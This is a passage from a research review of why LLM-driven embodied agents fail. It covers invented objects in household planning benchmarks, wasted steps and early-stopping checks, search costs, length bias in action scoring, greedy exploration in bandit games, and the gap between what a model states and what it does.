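| Model | Unchanged | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
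| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

Larger models mostly left out the irrelevant object, while smaller ones often included it. Overall, models invented the most in the unrelated scene. They usually invented less often on BEHAVIOR, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash invented nothing even in unrelated scenes.

Some of the inventions counted here are less serious than others. One model, told to shelve some books without bumping into a printer that wasn't there, added the condition that the robot must not touch the printer. The condition names a non-existent object but would hardly mislead a robot. Using "bucket" for an object listed as "pail" gets the name wrong rather than the room, but it still matters if the software needs the exact name. This would count as a robustness problem in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), meaning that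 performance looks adequate but changes when the input changes slightly.

More reasoning sometimes led to more errors. In unrelated VirtualHome scenes, 36% of the objects Gemini 2.5 Flash named were absent when it reasoned first, compared with 18% when it didn't. Written reasoning from two smaller models suggests how this can happen. It stated that the washing machine was missing from the list but that the task implied one, and the models then included it in the goal.

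Telling a model exactly what was wrong helped more than telling it only that something was wrong. In unrelated scenes, Llama 3 8B mentioned objects that were missing in 66% of checks. The rate was 59% after a message that its answer was inconsistent with the scene, and 25% when the message named the missing objects. Even then, the model often kept planning around objects it had just been told were absent.

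A model can invent nothing and still produce an incorrect plan. Among answers that invented nothing, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how often the model declined the task or returned an empty goal, as it should when the task is impossible. In VirtualHome scenes unrelated to the task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 74% of these answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66% and Llama 3.3 70B in 19%. In the rest, the models used other things that were in the room. Asked to turn on a missing washing machine, one model turned on the shower. Another correctly observed that there was no cat to pick up and stroke, but then set a goal of picking up some clothes.

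These substitutions can be worse than an invented object. The environment will reject a command to switch on a washing machine that isn't there, but it will run the shower if the agent chooses that instead.

When only one needed object was missing, the best of the five models tested on this point declined the task just 20% of the time. Expecting a refusal here is rather strict, since a person who is out of soap might reasonably load the dishwasher anyway and mention the problem. The unrelated scenes are better evidence that the models didn't know when to refuse, because there was nothing useful to do in them.

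### Which mistakes have become rarer

*NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the EAI researchers ran that year with a new hidden test set. The table compares its results with those of o1-preview from the original study. Each cell gives the VirtualHome score, then the BEHAVIOR score, in percent. The test sets differ, so small differences between the 2024 and 2025 columns mean little.

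| Stage | o1-preview, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Winning team, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation (F1) | 43 / 82 | 38 / 85 | 65 / 100 |
| Subgoal plans that reach the goal | 89 / 60 | 71 / 59 | 79 / 97 |
| Action plans that reach the goal | 65 / 81 | 68 / 72 | 83 / 98 |
| Rules for actions (F1) | 48 / 70 | 45 / 58 | 100 / 100 |

Without special preparation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was not clearly better than o1-preview. The winning team improved its results by teaching models the simulators' rules. It had a strong model draft answers, ran them through the benchmark's checker, and returned any errors for correction up to eight times. It then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. On BEHAVIOR, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters wrote successful action plans for 98% of tasks after this training.

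The second-placed team did no training. It had a model turn past errors into general rules, such as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting", and added them to the prompt. Bao and colleagues report that explicit rules and checklists sharply reduced missing steps and affordance errors. Such mistakes are comparatively easy to remove because one rule covers many cases.

The remaining failures are more often plans that run but miss the goal. In VirtualHome, 94% of the winning team's action plans ran without an error but only 83% succeeded, so about two thirds of its failures were of this kind. For o1-preview in 2024, the share was only about a fifth, since most of its failed plans could not run. Bao and colleagues also name spatial relations as a persistent weakness, and Lei and Liang's results from November 2026 suggest the same.

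Other 2026 results show uneven progress among models without this preparation. *ReCAPA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet's action plans reached the goal in 68% of BEHAVIOR tasks, up from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but still below o1-preview. Small models are much weaker. In *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 32% of VirtualHome action-sequencing tasks, and on 36% with the paper's proposed method.

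The robot studies in the previous section give more recent but less direct evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra was good at interpreting instructions and usually identified what to do with an object, so crude planning mistakes no longer explain most of its failures. But it misjudged spatial relations, as when it wrongly concluded that a mug was hanging on its peg.

That mistake also concerns the goal, since the agent believed it had finished. VIGIL separately scores whether an agent can tell that it has finished, by checking both the state of the world and the agent's final report about it. In one of its eight groups of tasks, most models bring about the required state in more than 80% of episodes, but they can still fail to recognise that they have done so.

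## Where do the wasted steps come from?

An agent can waste steps on actions that the environment accepts. It may repeat a failed move, return to a cupboard it has already searched, take a longer route than necessary, or keep acting after it has finished the task. It may also give up when a few more steps would have completed the task, which wastes all the steps it has already taken.

In text-based tests, much of the waste comes late in failed attempts, after progress has stopped. Lu and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld with a limit of 40 steps. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, averaged 13.8 redundancy steps (steps after the last new subgoal) per attempt. Successful attempts count as zero, so the average for failed attempts was about 18. The larger Llama 3.1 70B averaged about 10 per failed attempt and failed far less often. The prompt included an admissible-action list (the actions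 the environment will accept at that step), so probably few of these steps were infeasible. Some may have been useful searches, which count as redundant here because searching doesn't itself meet a subgoal.

### Repeating a failed action

In a deterministic world, an action that fails and changes nothing will fail again if the agent repeats it immediately. Only the agent's record of the failure can lead it to try something else.

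A test on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot benchmark, fits this explanation. According to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it could see its own history, but in only two when it could not. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept trying the same placing action. Four layouts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but an agent with no record of its last try would be expected to fail this way.

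Repeating an action can make sense on a physical robot, where the same command may have different results. If a grasp works 30% of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of three tries will succeed 66% of the time. A rule that ends a run whenever an action is repeated would prevent those recoveries. But if the grasp fails because the robot has misjudged the angle, more tries from the same angle will not help.

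An agent can also waste steps on actions that all succeed. In a 141-hour Minecraft test, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system, but it spent several hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Food is useful in the game, so each action could be justified on its own, but the agent could have used those hours to make progress.

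### Two ways to let an agent stop

Lu and colleagues tested whether agents could avoid some of this waste by ending hopeless attempts. In their intrinsic method, the prompt tells the agent that it may answer "EXIT" instead of choosing another action. In their extrinsic method, a second call to the same model reads the history after every action and answers yes or no to whether the attempt should end. The model is told to answer yes if the agent is repeating itself, is making no progress, seems to have finished, or cannot reach the goal. A combined version uses the extrinsic check to detect a possible exit and the intrinsic method to confirm it.

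The benefit of stopping is a fall in redundancy steps. To measure the harm, Lu and colleagues introduced progress degradation:

PD = max(PR without exit − PR with exit, 0)

PR is the progress rate. If an agent would have met all four subgoals but stops after three, PD is 25%. An agent that always quits after one step has almost no redundant steps, but it loses nearly all the progress it would have made.

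PD counts losses and ignores gains, so it can make stopping look worse than it is. With the combined method on ALFWorld, Llama 70B's average progress rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet its PD was 5.8 points, so gains on other tasks must have come to about 8.7 points. Running the same agent twice could also produce a positive PD if its results varied.

The next table shows the effect of the extrinsic check in three environments. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent finds and moves objects, and ScienceWorld simulates school experiments such as measuring a melting point. Each cell gives the success rate without and with the check, then the average number of steps.

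| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% → 20.9%; 33.4 → 9.6 | 41.1% → 16.1%; 27.1 → 6.6 | 8.9% → 7.8%; 38.5 → 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% → 70.2%; 19.0 → 13.4 | 49.1% → 42.0%; 26.4 → 13.3 | 34.4% → 27.8%; 31.4 → 17.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9% → 11.2%; 34.8 → 24.9 | 17.0% → 10.7%; 34.0 → 27.9 | 2.2% → 1.1%; 39.2 → 17.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2% → 57.5%; 25.9 → 20.5 | 49.1% → 37.5%; 25.5 → 13.3 | 15.6% → 3.3%; 36.9 → 9.5 |

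The check saved steps but lowered success in all 12 cases. Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which is fair for only some cases. Mistral 24B kept nearly all its successes on ALFWorld but lost about four fifths of them on ScienceWorld. Llama 8B lost very few of its successes on ALFWorld but more than half on BabyAI. Even Llama 70B, whose average progress fell by less than 4 points in each environment, had its success rate fall by 6 to 7 points.

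The intrinsic method cut Mistral 24B's success rate on ALFWorld to 31.3%. With Llama 8B on BabyAI, it preserved the full success rate but saved only 1.5 steps per attempt. The combined method often preserved more successes, but sometimes because it hardly ever stopped an attempt. For example, Mistral 24B's average on ALFWorld fell only from 25.9 steps to 25.7.

The results were just as uneven in two sets of games. On a set of planning puzzles, the extrinsic check made Llama 8B stop after an average of four steps, and its success rate fell from 11.7% to 1.7%. Llama 70B saved eight steps per puzzle, and its success rate fell only from 45% to 43.3%. A strictly worded version of the check made Llama 70B quit too easily, so Lu and colleagues gave it a milder one.

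### When is it worth giving up?

Stopping can be treated as one more action, to be compared with the others. Let p be the chance of eventually succeeding, R the value of success, c the cost of a step and n the expected number of steps still to come. Leaving aside other uses for the agent's time, it should continue when

p · R > c · n

Suppose a success adds 100 points to an agent's score, each step subtracts one, and the agent expects to use another 20 steps. It should go on if its chance of success is above 20%. If steps carry no penalty, as in a benchmark that reports only the success rate, stopping early can lower the agent's score but never raise it.

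How much a failed task matters also depends on what the agent could do next. Llama 8B used about 66 steps on BabyAI for every task it solved without the check, and about 41 with it. A robot with an endless queue of interchangeable jobs would therefore get more done by quitting early, despite abandoning many more of them, but someone who needs one particular job done would be much worse off. On ScienceWorld, Mistral 24B solved fewer tasks with the check and used more steps for each one it solved, about 285 instead of 237.

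Stopping early is more useful if another model can take over. Lu and colleagues had Mistral 24B start each ALFWorld task and hand it to Llama 70B when the extrinsic check triggered a stop, with the two models sharing a limit of 40 steps. The success rate rose by more than 10%. Llama 70B completed around 15 of the 134 tasks after a handover, though Mistral 24B had solved about half of those when it ran alone to the limit. Stopping too soon lost only two tasks that Mistral 24B had solved alone. These counts imply a success rate of roughly 69%, which is below the 76.1% that Llama 70B achieved working from the start. The handover therefore mainly makes sense when the stronger model is expensive or busy.

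All four models in this study are old, and stopping episodes early would prevent more successes with stronger models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed most of its unfinished RoboDojo episodes when it was allowed extra steps. A stopping rule tuned on an agent that rarely recovers would end many of those episodes before they succeeded.

### Carrying on after success

An agent that can't tell when it has finished may undo its own work, as GPT-6 Astra did with the headphones on RoboDojo. This could not happen in Lu and colleagues' tests, because those environments end the attempt as soon as the goal is met. An agent there gained nothing by noticing that a task was complete, but it could fail by wrongly believing that it was.

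The harm done by extra actions depends on the success criterion. In the piano task of AA-Robotics-Sim, Artificial Analysis requires the last keys pressed to match the melody. A robot that plays a wrong note can start again without penalty, but pressing another key after the final note would make a correct performance fail. In the coffee task, at least 150 ml of water must pass through the filter and no more than 5% may spill, so pouring a little too long is harmless unless too much of the water spills.

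An agent can also make a mistake by stopping as soon as an object is in place. A box counts as shelved only if it rests on the right shelf with the robot's hands away from it. The robot therefore still has to let go and step back, and doing so can knock the box over.

### Searching a large home

ALFWorld understates the effort of searching because its "go to" command takes one step however far away the target is. Returning to a distant shelf therefore takes no more steps than checking the next one along. *ProcWorld* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which distance matters. Its simulated homes have up to ten rooms and 243 objects. In the restricted settings, the agent can reach only places within 3 m or 1.5 m of where it stands, and it learns about the rest of the home by walking to the edge of the area it has seen or going through a door. It has 50 steps to complete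 a household task such as cleaning, heating or slicing something and putting it away.

Leading open models of the time had a success rate of 81.2% with a full view of the home and 19.1% with a partial view. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did better than the 7-billion-parameter version, but still succeeded only 29.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the smaller model.

Lack of information accounts for only part of this drop. With the full view, the agent could also jump straight to any location, so a good plan needed fewer moves than with a partial view, but the limit was 50 steps in both settings. Movement made up 53.5% of actions with the full view and 76.2% when the agent could reach only 1.5 m. In an attempt that used all 50 steps, that would leave about 23 steps for handling objects with the full view and about 12 with the 1.5 m reach.

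Wang and colleagues also gave the agent a map that let it return directly to places it had visited. If walking back one stretch at a time had used up most of the moves, the share of steps spent moving should have fallen, but it rose slightly, to 79.0%. The agents may have used the map to revisit places more often, or they may have spent most of their moves exploring new ground, which would be a sensible way to search. GPT-6 Astra's detours in the Galbot navigation tests are similarly ambiguous, because a long route can result from poor choices or from not knowing where the object is.

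### Steps and questions that buy information

In the bowl example from earlier, the best search order takes 1.5 stops on average, but an agent told where the bowl is needs only one. A correct answer therefore saves half a stop on average, and a question isn't worth asking if the trouble it causes, perhaps by interrupting a person at work, outweighs that saving.

The value rises quickly with the size of the search. With N equally likely places, a search takes (N + 1)/2 stops on average, so a correct answer saves (N − 1)/2. For 20 drawers that is 9.5 stops. The answer doesn't have to be fully reliable either. If it is right with probability q, and the agent searches the other 19 drawers when it is wrong, the average is

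q × 1 + (1 − q) × (1 + 10) = 11 − 10q stops.

With an answer that is right 80% of the time, the agent needs three stops instead of 10.5.

*Asking Before Acting* (2023) applied this idea to early language-model agents by letting them ask an outside source, such as a person, for information while they worked. On text-based household tasks and robot-arm tasks, agents that could ask questions did better and were more efficient than agents that had to find everything out by trial and error.

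When nobody can answer, the agent has to learn by experimenting, and models before the current generation were poor at this. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, in which an agent controls a robot that must build a given structure from blocks. Agents based on models such as GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash put some blocks in place but failed the hard tasks, which require forming hypotheses and experimenting to gain information. The researchers found these abilities "largely absent". GPT-6 Astra, a later model, sometimes moves just to get a better look, as it did with the vase.

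A penalty on every step can discourage this behaviour. If an attempt fails, the redundancy measure counts a useful look around as waste, just as it counts a loop. An agent that tries to keep that measure low may skip the search it needs to work out what to do.

### Wasted actions and time spent computing

An agent can waste few actions and still be very slow. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra spent far more time computing than moving, so cutting a few unnecessary movements would hardly shorten a run unless it also cut the model calls that produced them.

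In the RoboColiseum tests, the number of steps and the time taken did not always rise together. When the robot got no feedback about how far each movement had missed its target, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Success on the instruction-following tasks fell from 90% to 80%. Each decision was slightly quicker, so the extra time came from making more of them. Without depth information, success also fell to 80% and the robot used more movement steps, but the average run took less time.

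On BabyAI, the extrinsic exit check halved Llama 70B's average number of steps, from 26.4 to 13.3. But each step needed two model calls, one to act and one to decide whether to stop, so the total number of calls barely changed. The check produces only a one-word answer, and Lu and colleagues found that total token use still fell. They suggest checking every two to five steps to reduce computation further, though a stuck agent would then run for a few more steps before the check stopped it.

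## Why does a model with broad knowledge still choose a worse action?

In a simulated kitchen, an agent making a salad may keep trying to put lettuce on a cutting board that already holds a tomato, although this board takes only one item at a time. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how a model that knows a lot about cooking can still fail in a particular kitchen. Not knowing the rule is only one possible cause. The agent's software may give the action a high score because of how its name is worded. The model may also have worked out a better move and then repeated a familiar one, or it may have missed the tomato.

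Each cause needs a different remedy, but watching the agent fail does not show which cause is responsible. The most useful experiments change one thing, such as the names of the options or the quality of the agent's view, and keep the rest of the task the same.

### General knowledge and local rules

A model's household knowledge can be right in general but leave out details that matter in a given home. In one of Tan and colleagues' VirtualHome tasks, the agent has to fetch milk and chips, turn on the television and sit down. It can't turn on the television with both hands full, so it must first put something down. *TESS* (2026) found similar gaps when a language model wrote rules for simulating a home. The rules were mostly accurate, but they omitted that an agent with full hands can't operate anything else, that a dishwasher can't be opened while it's running, and that some devices must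 be plugged in. The models in *SIMMER* (2026) likewise tried to grab an egg while holding a bowl.

These examples don't settle the cause, because a model can know the rule about full hands but forget that its hands are full. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Semantic Bandits*, using a bandit problem, a game in which the player repeatedly picks from options with unknown payoffs. The three options were worth 75, 50 and 25 points on average. In the simplest version the payoffs never varied, so the player could learn an option's value from one try.

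The experiment changed only the names of the options. In a farming version, the helpful names were "Productive Grassland" for the best field and "Arid Desert" for the worst. The misleading names swapped the two, and the control names were random strings. In a second version, the model recommended clothes to a user whose preferences and climate the prompt described. The table gives the regret, which is the reward lost compared with always picking the best option, scaled so that always picking the worst option gives 1.

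| Model and scenario | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, farm | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, clothing | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B, farm | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, clothing | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, farm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

A standard algorithm that ignores names scored 0.15. With misleading names, OLMo chose the worst field almost every time and never explored enough to find that the "desert" yielded three times as much. The names of the clothes influenced Gemini's choices, but the names of the fields did not. With only ten runs per condition, the smaller differences mean little, but the largest are hard to explain by chance.

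Deliberately misleading names are a harsher test than most real kitchens. Removing general knowledge altogether would be a mistake, because models often did better than the algorithm when names were helpful. A warning that names might be misleading usually reduced regret when they were, but usually increased it when they were helpful.

Models choose much better actions when they are told the local rule. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used text games that announced that the usual cooking rules did not apply. The strongest systems followed the announced rules in 90% to 99% of the situations tested. Explicit rules also improved plans in the competition described earlier. General knowledge does the most harm when the local rule is hidden and the agent doesn't look for it.

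### When a likely phrase beats a better action

SayCan and similar systems use a language model's probabilities to score a list of actions, so the wording of an action affects its chance of being chosen. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If action aₖ consists of Nₖ tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, its probability given the observation s is

P_token(aₖ | s) = ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | s, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

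Each action's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it. Dividing the score of aₖ by the sum of the scores of all available actions gives the probability that the agent chooses aₖ. Every token probability is below 1, so each extra token lowers the score.

Suppose an agent can either "wait", a single token with probability 0.2, or "open the top drawer", four tokens with probability 0.5 each. The second action's tokens are all more likely than "wait", but their product is

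0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

The agent therefore waits 76% of the time (0.2 out of a total of 0.2625), and would do so even if the drawer contained what it needed.

Tan and colleagues' first correction, token normalisation, divides the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens:

log P_tn(aₖ | s) = log P_token(aₖ | s) / Nₖ

This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Opening the drawer now scores 0.5 and waiting scores 0.2, so the agent opens the drawer 71% of the time.

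Token normalisation can overcorrect, because once a model has produced the start of a word, the rest is often nearly certain. In Tan and colleagues' model, "chop" consists of "ch" and "op". The first piece usually had a probability of up to 20%, and the second then had 90% to 99%. Take 0.1 and 0.95 as an example. The product is 0.095, but the geometric mean is about 0.31, so "chop" would now beat a one-token word with a probability of 0.2. It wins only because of where the software happens to split the word. Word normalisation avoids this by dividing by the number of words, Wₖ:

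log P_wn(aₖ | s) = log P_token(aₖ | s) / Wₖ

"Chop" then keeps its score of 0.095. The drawer keeps its 0.5, since each of its tokens is a whole word.

Tan and colleagues compared the three scores while training LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, by reinforcement learning on four kitchen and household tasks. With word normalisation, the model learned the best behaviour in all four. Without normalisation, it learned quickly at first on three tasks, but its performance then suddenly collapsed. Token normalisation slowed learning on the two kitchen tasks. Each result is an average of three runs, so the evidence that some normalisation is needed is stronger than the evidence that word normalisation works better than token normalisation.

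Tokens that are easy to predict also distort scores outside robotics. *LBR* (2026) studied systems that recommend products by scoring their names, and found that dividing by length can favour long names, which often contain more predictable tokens. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens doesn't fully solve this, because whole words can also be easy to predict, as "up" is after "pick". Length correction is still used to choose game commands. For example, *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) averages scores over tokens.

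Features of the wording other than length also matter. Tan and colleagues found that leaving "the" out of "pick up the tomato" made "tomato" extremely unlikely, and they advise mentioning an object several times in the observation to raise its probability. Neither change affects what picking up the tomato would achieve. So even with a perfect correction for length, the score would measure how well the words fit, not the expected return Q defined in the first section.

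Length bias is unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's trouble with mugs and tubes, because the agent reasons in writing and then names one action rather than adding up scores for a list of phrases. Some systems that do choose from a list avoid the bias by labelling each option with a single letter and comparing the letters' scores.

### Settling for a familiar option

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a bandit problem with 5, 10 or 20 buttons and 50 presses. Each button's reward varied randomly around that button's average, and the prompt listed the earlier presses and rewards. To do well, a model has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then mostly stay with it.

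Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, played 64 versions of the game. When there were ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the other two tried 65%, although 50 presses were more than enough to try them all. The models rarely tried a new button after about ten presses. When they didn't write out their reasoning before each choice, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

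The smallest model also tended to copy the action it saw most often. When the history repeated one action many times, the model chose that action up to 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it still favoured the best button it had already tried and left better ones undiscovered, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness.

When the largest model had to try every button once at the start, it came close to the performance of UCB, a standard algorithm for bandit problems. The model could evidently use the rewards it had seen, but without this requirement it didn't try enough of the buttons to find the others. A household robot can't always be made to try every action once, since one of those actions might be dropping a mug.

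Newer models explore better, but they may still repeat themselves more than good human players do. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 text games with hidden, often absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. In games that stayed the same between attempts, consecutive action sequences had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the three best people on each game. After a worse attempt, those people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

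The agents in this comparison range from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the averages may be unfair to the strongest. Repetition can also help. The best of the 21 to 30 human players on each game reached an average peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5. But across all attempts, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and those players averaged 53.5. An agent that sticks with a decent strategy is less likely to get a brilliant result, but it also gets fewer bad ones.

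Greed can also take the form of poor planning. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were dangerous for which guests. It then gave each arriving guest a room that was safe at that moment, until a later guest had nowhere safe to sleep. On its next attempt it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

### Correct reasoning, wrong choice

The inn is an example of what researchers call the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the relevant facts, or even the right answer, but doesn't act on them. To measure this gap, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to do the UCB calculation itself. UCB adds each button's average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often, and chooses the button with the highest total.

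The model's calculation identified the correct button in 87% of steps. In those steps, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) These two choices can differ only when the model has never pressed the correct button, so in that 58% of steps it worked out that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried.

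For a smaller model, failing to work out the answer was a much bigger problem than failing to act on it. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and three options. The model calculated correctly in only 13.7% of steps, and made the correct choice in 41.6% of those. After it was trained as an agent that reads research papers, these figures rose to 16.5% and 50.3%.

Reinforcement learning reduced greediness but did not remove it. After 30,000 training updates, Schmied and colleagues' smallest model lost less reward, and the share of the ten buttons it tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for pressing a new button during training raised that share from 50% to 70%. Training on examples of UCB's play worked better and brought the model's losses close to UCB's. All of these results come from small models in simple games. Unlike an embodied task, a bandit has no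 rooms to search or objects to break, and a bad press has no lasting effect.

Li, Krishnan and Padman looked for the same gap in newer systems, most of them fast models that pick from a list of actions in one pass, without written reasoning. For each of 19,663 situations, many from ALFWorld and other text worlds, they asked a system what to do next. They separately asked it factual questions, such as what the agent was holding and whether its last action had worked. In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong choices were in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

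That figure makes the gap look larger than it is. GPT-6.1, the only system that reasoned before answering, had the highest share, at 85%. But when the researchers replayed those supposed errors, its choice was as good as the official answer in 34% of cases in ALFWorld, 64% in BabyAI and 96% in TextWorld, a set of cooking games. The factual questions also may not have covered everything the decision required.

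To rule that out, Li, Krishnan and Padman constructed 1,200 situations in which four facts and a short ordered list of rules determined the correct action. A fast commercial model called JEV always chose correctly when given only the facts, and it could read those facts almost perfectly from a history of events. But when it had to choose an action from the history, its accuracy was 79%, so it did not reliably combine the two steps. Adding a summary of the four relevant facts raised accuracy to 97%, while adding a summary of irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%.

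GPT-6.1 chose correctly from the history 93% of the time. It had all four facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of the other errors began with a misreading. Reasoning before acting seems to close much of the gap that fast models have on problems of this kind.

On real ALFWorld situations, JEV had a different difficulty. It could describe the kitchen but often didn't identify which part of the task came next. Giving it the relevant facts improved its accuracy by only 5 percentage points, while giving it the next subgoal, such as fetching an object or heating it, improved accuracy by 16 points. GPT-6.1 was already right 95% of the time in these situations, and no extra information improved its accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

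Written reasoning doesn't guarantee that facts control the choice, however. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small reasoning model, in a text grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They divided the expected loss from each move into two parts:

expected loss = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

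The loss from a poor move has two parts. The first, the belief-action gap, is how much worse the move is than the best one given what the model appears to believe. The second is what the agent could gain by knowing the true state before moving. Reasoning cut the gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the researchers' estimate of the model's belief about its position became less precise. These figures are rough because they depend on values the researchers inferred from the model's own moves, and those values predicted only 45% of its moves in new states.

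Okcu and colleagues found more direct evidence by interrupting the model as it reasoned and asking for its preferred move and its account of the facts. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether a reported fact was correct. In 66 of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all its reports stayed correct. They also describe three cases in which the model reported a wall and walked into it anyway.

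The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, which is not a fault in itself, since the first half may be enough. The written reasoning strongly influenced the choice. When Okcu and colleagues paired a grid with reasoning copied from a different situation, the model usually favoured the move that suited the copied text over the one it had originally made in that grid.

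### Does a better view lead to better choices?

If an agent reasons well but sees badly, a more accurate view should improve its choices. Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Each part has two positions, and hidden connections determine which parts can move at any moment. The agent chooses a part, a robot arm tries to move it, and the agent has 20 tries to release the final part.

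OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, attempted the same puzzle with ordinary colour images, images with depth information, or an exact text description of every part's position. It solved the puzzle in eight of ten trials with each. It was quickest with ordinary colour images, reaching eight successes within 11 steps, and needed 15 steps with the exact description. A simple trial-and-error strategy modelled on human behaviour always succeeded.

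The images caused mistakes. On average, o1 misjudged the result of 22% of its actions with colour images, 27% with depth images and 5% with the exact description, which left nothing to misperceive. For reasons that are unclear, its solutions were slower in the conditions where it made fewer of these mistakes.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes were helping, so they added some on purpose. They gave GPT-4o exact descriptions of a simulated lockbox, but with a set probability they reversed the reported result of its action. Without false reports, it solved the puzzle in 23% of 30 trials. Success peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, and fell at higher rates. Reports that are false half the time carry no information, so the model did best when its feedback carried very little.

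Repetition is a likely explanation. With accurate reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop, a sequence of at least three actions that the model later repeated. Loops became less common as the share of false reports rose, were rarest at the same 40%, and conditions with fewer loops had more successes. After an accurate report that nothing has moved, the model faces the same situation and may repeat the same action. A false report changes the situation described to the model, which can lead it to try something new.

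The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Ten trials are too few to show that plain images are better than exact descriptions, and the simulation used a different model from the physical tests. Zenkri and Brock present the simulation as support for a plausible mechanism and note that both models are out of date. The obvious next test, which they did not run, would be to prevent loops directly while keeping the feedback accurate. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that better sensors alone will fix an agent that keeps repeating the same action.

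In other tasks, better information does help. *Dive into the Scene* (2026) helped a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, focus on the relevant parts of an image, and its success rate on a set of basic navigation tasks rose from 36.3% to 40.7%. The camera on a second arm also helped GPT-6 Astra with the flower and vase task described earlier.

Missing history can harm an agent's choices far more than a blurred image when the current view lacks a fact the choice depends on. When Li, Krishnan and Padman removed the record of past events from ALFWorld situations that depended on an earlier observation, JEV's accuracy fell from 87% to 14%. In BabyAI, where the current view mostly determines the next move, removing the history made little difference, and one model improved slightly.

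### Which explanations hold up?

Length bias is the best-supported explanation because it follows from how phrase probabilities are calculated, but it applies only to agents that score phrases by their probability. Experiments also directly support the explanation that general knowledge conflicts with local facts. Changing only the names turned good choices into terrible ones in at least some models, and supplying the missing rules improved household plans.

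Greediness is a well-supported explanation for poor choices in small models, because forcing them to try every action nearly removed the problem. For the strongest current models, the evidence is limited to a comparison with selected human players and a handful of striking cases. Fast models that answer without reasoning do show a gap between knowing and doing. The gap looks much smaller in GPT-6.1, where many apparent cases were good choices or misreadings.

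Agents choose worse actions when their view of the environment leaves out a fact they need. It is harder to defend the popular idea that current agents reason well and only perceive poorly. The lockbox results contradict it for two older models, and nobody has run the same test on a model like GPT-6 Astra.

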